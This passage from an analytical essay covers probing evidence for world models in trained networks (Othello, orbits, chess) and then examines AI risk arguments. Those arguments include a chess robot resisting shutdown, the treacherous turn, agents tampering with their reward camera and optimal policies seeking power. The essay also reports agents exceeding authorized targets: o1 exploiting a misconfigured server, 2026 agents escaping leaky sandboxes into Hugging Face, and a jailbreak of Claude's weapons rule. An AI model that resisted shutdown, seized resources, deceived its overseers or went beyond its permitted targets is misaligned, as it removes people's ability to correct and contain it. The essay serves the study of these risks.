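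The training data seem to matter a lot. The random-game version of Othello-GPT did well on the compression and distinction tests, while the championship version did badly on both. Expert games and shortest routes rarely include strange moves and what follows them, which may be why networks trained on them learn poorer world models. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared several objectives on Manhattan taxi rides. The best result came from next-latent prediction, which trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. A network trained this way gave identical continuations in 71% of cases where two routes led to the same state, so poor compression is at least partly a result of how researchers train these networks.

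Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model treats two sets of clues as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements open. The tests used models from early 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

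A network may represent something well enough for one task and fail to use it for another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive-bias probe". The researchers train the network further on a small new task and look at how it generalizes from a few examples, without reading its activations. A network that relies on a world model should generalize consistently with the states of that world.

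In the simplest version, they give each state a random label of 0 or 1, show the network some labelled examples and ask it to label the rest. Over many such tasks they estimate

R = P(same label | same state) and D = P(different labels | different states),

and rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect. A network could get a perfect R by giving everything the same label, but its D would then be poor.

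A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D after training on 20 million Othello games. An untrained transformer given the same exercises scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the games had not taught the first one to treat the board as the natural basis for a new task. Networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves. A network trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

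This seems to conflict with the original Othello result, in which a probe read more than 98% of squares correctly. The two findings can both hold if the activations contain the full board but further training builds on the part that matters for legal moves. The original interventions would not have revealed this, because they tested only the effect on legal moves.

The researchers' main example was astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula to match those predictions, it found a different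 one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a system given the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the design of the experiment. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with no indication that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space. A network with such a rough map could hardly calculate distances, which it would need to calculate forces.

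They trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When a network was given only the last two, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from it with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. With 100 past positions, the fit for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could read the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

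A transformer can therefore fail a test for Newton's world model because it has Kepler's, so failing the test does not show that it has no world model. Liu and colleagues' reply is weaker as a defence of the original network, because they used a simpler version of the task and different training. They also used probes without interventions, so they did not show that their networks calculated the next position from the force or the ellipse. And a network with Kepler's model would still have trouble with a problem about forces.

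### Chess against an adversary

Ordinary test games can hide a network's weaknesses because they resemble the games it learned from. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for games that would expose these weaknesses. They trained 24 transformers on chess, using six sets of games and four training objectives. The models trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games.

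An adversary then played white against each model. It made only legal moves, but always chose the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It eventually forced an illegal move from every model, and did so in nearly every game against most of them. One of the most robust models, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in just under 40% of games that started from familiar openings and in 86% of games that started with 60 random moves. Its apparent grasp of the rules depended heavily on how closely positions resembled those in its training data.

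A single illegal move does not prove that a network has no record of the board, since people who know the rules also make mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer, and another adversary chose moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. This adversary was not very effective at causing illegal moves. When it did cause one in a model with a large training set, the move was illegal even on the board that the probe reported in at least 80% of cases, so the model played it even though its activations contained information that ruled it out. Training models to make the board easier to read also did little to reduce their illegal moves.

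The researchers conclude that the board readings had little causal role in most of their models. That may be true of the last layer, but a network could use a record of the board in earlier layers and leave an unused copy in the last one. In Othello-GPT, the interventions worked best when they began in the middle layers. The chess results don't rule out such an earlier record, but if one existed, it wasn't reliable enough to prevent illegal moves.

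### What a successful probe can support

A probe's success means little unless the probe does better than both the same probe on an untrained network and an equally simple function of the input. Even a successful intervention shows only that the network uses the record for the task and inputs that researchers tested. For Othello-GPT, both probes and interventions provide strong evidence. Interventions on the spatial directions in Llama partly succeeded, but it is less clear that the probes found more than the text already contained.

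None of this shows that the record is part of a coherent whole. A probe could almost always identify which corner the random-walk taxi network was on, but the network's implied map was impossible. Networks may well combine a partial world model with rules of thumb, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* suggests for Othello-GPT. It is then more useful to ask which facts such a network tracks and when it stops using them than to ask whether it "has" a world model.

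If a record of the current state counts as a world model, sceptics about language models can no longer assume that training on sequences cannot produce one. A probe for the current state cannot show whether such networks also have foresight, which would take evidence that they look ahead internally. An incoherent map is not much reassurance either, because the taxi network trained on shortest routes had one and still found the best route to nearly every destination it was given.

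## Early AI risk arguments and their assumption of an explicit planner

The people who first argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic mostly described a machine that observes its surroundings, models them, predicts the result of each possible action and takes the action with the best result. *Advanced nonagent*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that talking about such "observe-model-predict-act" agents is the most natural way to divide up the subject. Language models do not obviously work this way, so it matters how much the early arguments depend on this description.

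### Chess robots and paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in a talk that year (published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so by its own standards, letting someone switch it off is one of the worst things it could do. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

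Omohundro said his argument applied whether engineers built such a system from neural networks or theorem provers, but he expected it to have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". An implicit world model could supply that ability, so his argument did not assume a separate module for one.

Omohundro introduces the explicit design later, as a prediction about where self-improvement leads. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent others cannot exploit must behave as if it gives every outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. He expected a self-improving AI to look for and remove such flaws in itself, and to write down its goals as an explicit utility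 function. But an agent can behave as if it maximizes utility without calculating anything, as the lookup robot does in its usual corridor. Also, a system that looks for its own weaknesses before anyone has exploited them must already have considerable foresight.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) was less sure that consistency always benefits an agent. An agent that never meets anyone offering exploitative bets may lose little by having incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Bostrom included foresight in his definition of intelligence, which was roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He defended the orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also defended the instrumental convergence thesis, which states that some intermediate goals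 would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that only had to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check its count again, if doing so had no downside for it.

Bostrom allowed for an intelligent process unlike a human mind, with no clear equivalent of beliefs or desires. But he wrote that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize the value of these intermediate goals, so in his version the agent has to work out that they are useful. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while people can still stop it and moves against them once they can't. Such an AI would have to base its present behaviour on a prediction about power it does not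 yet have.

### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the most explicit planner in this literature. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, designed it to earn as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about at the start. In each cycle the agent outputs an action a and receives an input x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. In cycle k it chooses

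aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W,

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs x₁ … xₘ when it receives a₁ … aₘ.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. W includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce the future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The square bracket contains the total reward in that future, from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. Each Σ(x) sums over the possible inputs, and each max(a) assumes that the agent will take the best available action at that point. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

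In AIXI, W can be identified as the world model and the alternating sums and maxima as the planner. AIXI is uncomputable, so no one could run it. Hutter also describes a version limited to programs of length l and running time t, which needs computation of the order of t × 2^l. If programs are 100 bits long, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, 2^l is already around 10³⁰.

AIXI is also a poor fit for the story of the chess robot. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent and an environment that interact only through actions, observations and rewards. Every program in AIXI's rule receives all m actions, so the agent has no hypothesis in which its own computation stops. It could learn to avoid actions that lead to long stretches without reward, but it can't represent itself as a machine that can be unplugged. A perfect planner whose world model leaves out the planner itself may therefore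 lack the foresight that self-preservation needs.

### Where foresight enters the argument

The instrumental convergence argument has a short core:

1. Some resources help with many different goals.
2. The agent chooses actions for their consequences.
3. So the agent will seek those resources.

The first step is about the environment. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) says that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually improves an agent's results. This doesn't depend on the agent having a world model, since a robot without one would still get further on a full battery.

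The argument introduces foresight at its second step, but its conclusion requires more foresight than that step provides. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the case for self-protection to a line that depends on the clause "being turned off means that you play no chess". The robot can act on this fact only if its model includes it. A chess engine chooses moves for their consequences and may look many moves ahead, but its model covers only the board. MuZero has an explicit transition model and a tree search, but neither gives it a reason to protect its power supply.

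The agent must also predict that the benefits of getting the resource outweigh the drawbacks in its actual situation. Bostrom accepts that agents that can't easily acquire resources, or that have equally powerful rivals, may do better not to try. The argument therefore requires more than an explicit planner, which guarantees only that the system compares options in some way. The system must also predict the relevant consequences, act on those predictions, and be in a situation where seeking power serves its goals.

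### Six assumptions about a reward-seeking agent

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) states its assumptions more openly than most arguments of this kind. Its example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement-learning agent as its reward. The agent's observations fit both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees. If the agent holds a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera, its reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent has reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

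Cohen set out most of the assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter added the last in an article for The Decoder. In brief, they are:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not begin with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis.
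- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- An agent could, in principle, gain enough power to secure its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in direct competition.

The agent is assumed to plan because, to decide correctly whether to run a test, it has to compare a future in which it runs the test with one in which it doesn't. Suppose the box is stuck at 0.6, running a test loses the agent one unit of reward, and the agent could obtain a steady 1 by controlling the camera. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of one half and expects 1,000 more rewards, the expected gain from testing is about 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 200 units. If the probability is one in a billion and only five rewards remain, the expected gain is about two billionths of a unit, so the agent should not run the test.

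By the same reasoning, the agent would not stop at a piece of paper. In Cohen's account, it would keep acting to raise its chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, because under its objective the effort is not wasted. Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with people for all usable energy, and they suggest that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include humans.

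Cohen does not think every advanced agent must satisfy the planning assumption, and he has designed one that doesn't, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He told the interviewer that engineers could deliberately build in such planning or come across it while searching through possible policies. The assumption is therefore about what the agent can work out, and either an explicit or an implicit world model could satisfy it. He also thinks the argument fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis that winning brings reward is so much simpler than one about computers on planet Earth that the program would never test the alternative.

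### Optimal policies without a planner

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the convergence argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), measures the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there on average, over a distribution of reward functions R:

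POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R would collect starting from s, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for the current step because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

In a simple example, a robot at a fork can go left into a cupboard, where an operator will switch it off, or right into a hall with three rooms, where it can stay in whichever room it enters. Each of the four end states gets a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and nothing else affects the total. The cupboard has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. If γ is close to 1, the optimal policy turns right for about three quarters of reward functions,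 because each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward and three of the four are rooms.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the robot chooses. A two-line list, "turn right, then enter the second room", is an optimal policy for a quarter of the reward functions. The theorems therefore assume an optimal policy but not a planner. Foresight still matters in practice, because an optimal policy takes the action that an agent with perfect foresight would choose in every situation it covers. Writing such a list by hand is possible for a fork and a hall but not for an environment as complex as an economy.

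Trained networks fall well short of optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaced the optimality requirement with a weaker condition on how easily changes to a decision procedure's parameters, such as its goal, can redirect its choices. Some procedures that choose partly at random meet this condition. Still, both papers count possible goals or settings, and training does not draw from these at random. If training reliably produced robots that prefer the cupboard, the fact that most other settings lead to the hall would give their operator no reason to worry.

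### Rewriting the argument for trained networks

Language models made these gaps harder to ignore. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers a kind of model-based learning in which people build foresighted planning into the architecture, so it "definitely happens". In a network trained only to produce good outputs, such planning may or may not happen.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this a condition of his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering or persuasion, and that also have *agentic planning* and *strategic awareness*. A system has agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately the effects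 of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A chess engine plans but lacks strategic awareness. A chatbot that can explain why a general would seize a radio station has some of the relevant knowledge, but the explanation does not show that it uses this knowledge to plan.

Carlsmith's conditions describe what a system does with information and don't specify a module for doing it. He also split the argument into six claims, from the feasibility of such systems by 2070 to the permanence of the harm, which makes it easier to challenge one piece at a time. Multiplying his probabilities for the claims gave 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

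In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann tried to explain how training could produce a system of this kind. They considered a large network that developers first train to predict data and then adjust with rewards based on human judgements. Such a network could learn facts about itself and its training, find ways to earn reward that its judges would reject if they noticed them, and come to represent goals that extend beyond its training tasks. If it favoured actions it expected to serve those goals, the old argument that such systems seek power would apply. It might also behave well during training for the same reason, so high reward would be weak evidence that its goals were good.

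This account moves the planner inside the network, where it would be a learned optimiser or something less clearly structured. *General agents need world models* gives this possibility some support, citing evidence that even model-free agents may learn planning algorithms. But engineers cannot identify such a planner from the system's design, as they can with AIXI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume even less internal structure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide intelligence into prediction and steering. A driver on the way to the airport uses prediction to anticipate when a traffic light will change, and steering to find a series of turns that gets her there. They argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks will make it good at steering, whatever mechanism it uses, and that a system that steers well will act as though it wants things.

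One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to start the server in a way that also revealed the secret. A planner of the kind Omohundro described would have worked around the obstacle in this way. The result does not show how o1 found the route, or whether training had simply made it persistent and familiar with such tools.

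### Hindsight and imitation as substitutes

A system could also seek resources without predicting what they are for, if training had rewarded it for doing so. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | h),

where R is the reward that followed action a, b is the average reward, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely after the history h. Suppose an agent requests extra computing time in half of its training runs. It finishes the task in 60% of those runs and 40% of the others. With a reward of 1 for finishing, the average is 0.5, so requests receive an average push of +0.1 and their absence receives −0.1. After enough updates the agent will request extra time almost always. It may do so even for a task that needs none, if it has never had to tell the two kinds apart.

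Training rewards actions after their consequences have occurred, so an agent can learn effective habits without predicting those consequences. These habits work only in situations similar to those in training, and no laboratory deliberately lets thousands of agents try to take over its data centre to see which attempts work. An agent that had learned to request computing time might repeat the request when an operator refused, much as the lookup robot keeps to its list when somebody moves the vase. Habit is most convincing as a substitute for foresight for acquiring resources that appear throughout training, such as time, money, access and information.

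A language model could also imitate strategies in its training text, which includes histories of coups, business strategy, hacking guides and stories about machines that deceive their makers. A model that continues such text well could reproduce a strategy that someone else thought through, even if the model doesn't plan ahead itself. If developers connect its outputs to tools, the strategy could have real effects.

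Text also contains people who obey rules, resign when asked and hand over their keys, so imitation by itself does not favour seeking power. Cohen and his colleagues discuss imitation learning as a way to avoid the problem they describe, though they have concerns about it. The behaviour a model copies will depend on the situation it appears to be in and on its later training. A copied plan must also fit present circumstances. If the villain in a story escapes through an unlocked server and the real server is locked, the model needs another story to copy or some way of working out what to do.

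### What remains if the planner goes

Critics can fairly object that these revisions keep the old conclusion without the premise that supported it. In the early argument, power-seeking followed from planning. If people now reach the same conclusion about systems built without a planner, citing habits learned from reward or patterns copied from text, they may have settled on the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterward.

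The reply is that the arguments never required a separate planner. Omohundro allowed any architecture with some ability to model the effects of its actions, Bostrom allowed minds quite unlike ours, and Cohen allowed rational planning to come from a search over policies. On this reading, AIXI was a convenient ideal, and language models are another way to get actions that depend on predicted consequences. The history supports the reply, but the arguments still justify less confidence than they did for explicit planners. AIXI's formula shows that it plans, whereas the claim that a trained network plans needs empirical evidence. The two substitutes are weaker still, because they make power-seeking depend on what a particular system practised or read, rather than follow from nearly any goal.

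The first step of the convergence argument holds without a planner, since computing time is just as useful to a machine that acquires it by reflex. Part of the conclusion also holds, because training can produce a system that gathers familiar resources across many tasks, and a capable system with that habit could do serious damage. Its operators would have a reasonable chance of noticing before it did, because there is no reason to expect a habit that doesn't depend on foresight to stop when someone is watching, unless training also rewarded stopping.

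The behaviours that would be hardest to catch require a system to compare possible futures. It would have to do this to find a new way round an off switch, or to decide whether an experiment on its own reward is worth the risk. The comparison could happen in a separate module, in a network's activations or in text the system writes before acting. A language model could copy a treacherous turn from a novel without comparing futures, but it would then turn on its operators at whatever cue it had learned from the novel, even if they could still shut it down.

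## The case that danger requires an explicit world model

If finding a way round an off switch requires comparing possible futures, a machine that can't predict the results of its actions is much less of a threat. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both say that language models have no proper world model, but they mean different things by the term, and only LeCun finds the lack of a world model reassuring.

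### LeCun on acting without prediction

LeCun uses "world model" to mean a transition model, by the definition he gave in a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He complained that everybody in AI was talking about agents, yet almost none of these agents could predict what their actions would lead to.

LeCun traces this failure to how language models learn. In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, reported by The Decoder, he argued that next-word prediction suits a finite vocabulary but not the physical world. He also compares a language model's training with a child's experience. A model may train on about 30 trillion words, which a person would need half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, around 10¹⁴ bytes, mostly through the eyes, and has learned about gravity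 and object permanence. Meanwhile, no robot can clear a dinner table. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him calling language models "completely useless" with real signals such as video.

In the debate, LeCun concluded that language models pose no existential threat at present, because they cannot truly plan and the danger arises only once systems become autonomous. Brown disagreed about their limits, pointing out that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data and develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He also warned about systems that form their own goals and deceive people.

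LeCun's explanation supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws from it. An agent that works on a computer sends commands and reads replies, and both are mostly text. If next-word prediction suits language because the vocabulary is finite, it may also suit predicting what a command will do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks language models handle sequences of symbols well. An agent could do a great deal of harm with sequences of symbols, without handling physical objects.

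### Marcus on unreliable models

Marcus's *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities, somewhat like a database. An ant has one, since it keeps track of its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. So does the chess program Stockfish, which updates a record of the board after every move. Marcus says nobody can point to the place where a language model stores all its information about a particular person, or to a procedure that updates this information.

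Marcus's main evidence is chess. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen could jump over a knight, it answered no and explained why, but a reader sent him a game in which ChatGPT had made that move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus also beat Grok 3 at tic-tac-toe by playing with the letters y and z instead of X and O, and Grok kept playing after he had three in a row. These tests date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about systems released in 2026, though they still illustrate how a system can state a rule and fail to apply it.

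Marcus regards the lack of a world model as a safety problem. Anthropic gave Claude a standing instruction not to help anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get around such rules, defeated it. He blames this on Claude's lack of a world model connecting the words of the rule to biology and to the conversation. That diagnosis goes beyond the evidence, because a system with an excellent world model could also give a rule too little weight.

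Marcus does not share the fear that superhuman AI is imminent, but he warned in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that governments using unreliable AI in war could cause thousands or even millions of deaths. In November 2026, he wrote in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that whether the models are "powerful" matters less than whether anyone can control them, and that they lack the common sense to refrain from harm.

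LeCun partly agrees. In his lecture at Brown University, he said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". His reassurance is therefore about catastrophe, particularly the kind that machines would scheme to bring about, whereas Marcus worries more about machines that cause harm by mistake.

### The argument step by step

LeCun's reasoning comes to roughly this:

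1. To pursue a goal dangerously, a system must predict the consequences of its actions.
2. Predicting consequences requires a world model.
3. Language models have no world model.
4. Therefore, language models cannot pursue goals dangerously.

A system can pursue goals dangerously without predicting anything, by gathering resources out of habit or copying a strategy from its training text. And blunders of the kind Marcus describes happen because a system fails to foresee something. So even if every premise were true, the conclusion would rule out only some of the ways a language model could do serious harm.

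Whether prediction requires a world model depends on what the term covers. A system that predicts that opening a valve will flood the basement must contain some information about valves and basements. If any such information counts as a world model, it is hard to deny that prediction requires one. If the term means a tidy, separate structure, people may not have one. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* argues that humans have world models only in the way that they have utility functions, meaning that their messy patterns of thought approximate the formal object when they work well. If people can plan this way, a network might be able to as well.

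A language model on its own has no separate module for prediction, but researchers disagree about whether it holds predictive information in some other form. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text well also learns a usable representation of the world. His opponents attribute the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of memorized text. Marcus allowed one possible exception, the network trained on Othello, but knew of no comparable result for more complicated games or open-ended environments.

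### A version without the ambiguity

Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the broad and narrow meanings of "world model". Its premises are that prediction requires predictive information (the broad meaning) and that language models have no dedicated module for prediction (the narrow meaning). It doesn't follow that language models cannot predict, because the information could be elsewhere in the network.

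It is easy to slip from saying that a system lacks an explicit world model to saying that it has none. Marcus sometimes writes that language models lack explicit world models, which is true of their design, and sometimes that they never induce proper models of anything, which only tests could establish. In a footnote, he says that by "world model" he doesn't mean a function that predicts the next state, and that he isn't clear what LeCun means by the term. Others expect a world model to form without a dedicated module. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that one will form inside a network if they train it on enough video, simulation and other data.

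A sceptic can repair the argument by using "explicit world model" throughout:

1. The hardest kinds of goal pursuit to stop require a system to predict, in situations unlike its training, what a series of actions will lead to.
2. Only a system that consults an explicit world model can make these predictions reliably enough.
3. Language-model agents do not consult an explicit world model.
4. Therefore, language-model agents cannot pursue goals in those ways.

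This version is valid, but its second premise is now a strong empirical claim about what training can't produce. LeCun's points about tokens and sensory data support that claim but don't prove it, and an agent that predicted well in an unfamiliar environment without such a module would be a counterexample. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that can write and run code might build a world model for itself.

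### LeCun's reading of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents followed. These have not worried LeCun, who told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He said they were supposed to be in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable and blames poor human oversight.

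He may well be right about the sandboxes, but a leak matters only if the agent inside can use it. Even a badly built sandbox would contain the lookup robot from the corridor. It is also odd to take comfort in the agents having followed orders, since Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off precisely because it does what its builders asked.

OpenAI has some evidence that the model matters as well as the sandbox. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These results deserve some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product, particularly since the score was perfect. Still, it is hard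 to attribute such a large gap between two models to leaky sandboxes.

Marcus drew the opposite lesson from the same incidents. He and LeCun both think the companies have been careless, but Marcus sees that as a reason for alarm. After Anthropic had an incident of its own, Marcus compared the agents to cars with defective brakes and called for taking them off the market until someone could fix them (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, 2026).

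### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

An agent may break into a system by repeating a known trick, so incidents of this kind are poor tests of foresight. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar turn-based games, is a better one. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player gets no instructions and nobody tells it the objective. It has to explore, and to turn what it observes into a world model that can predict future states. *OPINE-World* (2026) writes the problem as

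ωₜ = g(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the true state of the game, ωₜ is the picture that the player sees, aₜ is the player's action and T is the rule that produces the next state. The player has to learn enough about T to reach a goal it must also discover. A later level may add an object or action that its current model has no way of describing.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9%.

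On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many people instead compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one.

Astra probably didn't get its results by blind trial and error. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes included a compact notation for where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

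In a separate set-up, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules and a third to model the patrols. A fourth checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The patrol program comes close to being an explicit world model by the tests used for the robot systems. Astra wrote it to predict, and an engineer could find and query it. It is reasonable to guess that Astra's moves depended on it, but ARC Prize didn't test this. The main difference from the robot systems is that a language model wrote the program, so sceptics can no longer rely on the lack of such a module in the original design.

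### What a sceptic can still say

A sceptic could answer that the world model in these cases is outside the language model. Several successful systems fit that description, including *OPINE-World*, which builds a model of each game as a program and had a reported score of 78.4% on the benchmark's community leaderboard in July 2026. Even the plain harness results depend heavily on engineering. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations, so engineers supplied the persistence that Marcus requires of a world model.

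That fairly describes a language model by itself, but companies deploy agents with memory and tools, and these are the ones that could do damage. The two settings also gave Sol a better memory but no information about what any move would do, so the model still had to make the predictions.

A better objection is that the games may be less unfamiliar than they look. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) found that people and language models both guess some of the mechanisms before triggering them, by analogy with things they already know. Many of the rules also show up as small, visible changes on the screen. The paper suggests building games whose mechanisms contradict familiar expectations and whose solutions need longer plans. Before the Astra results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks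 does not prove flexibility in the real world. ARC Prize similarly concedes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

These objections limit what the scores can prove, but anyone who raises them concedes much of the original argument. Guessing a mechanism by analogy is still a way of predicting it, and people do it too. LeCun can also argue that solving a puzzle on a screen doesn't show whether a language model could run a kitchen, and the results are no evidence against that. A company's computer network is messier than any of these games, and the company's staff may notice an intruder and respond. But the network is more like the games than the kitchen, and much of its software is documented.

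## The case that danger depends on prediction and planning learned inside the network

Engineers choose a network's architecture and training objective, but not the computation that training produces. If that computation includes predicting outcomes and comparing them, the system has a planner even though nobody designed one. People who tie danger to learned planning think such a planner could be as dangerous as one that engineers built, and harder to deal with because nobody wrote down its goal.

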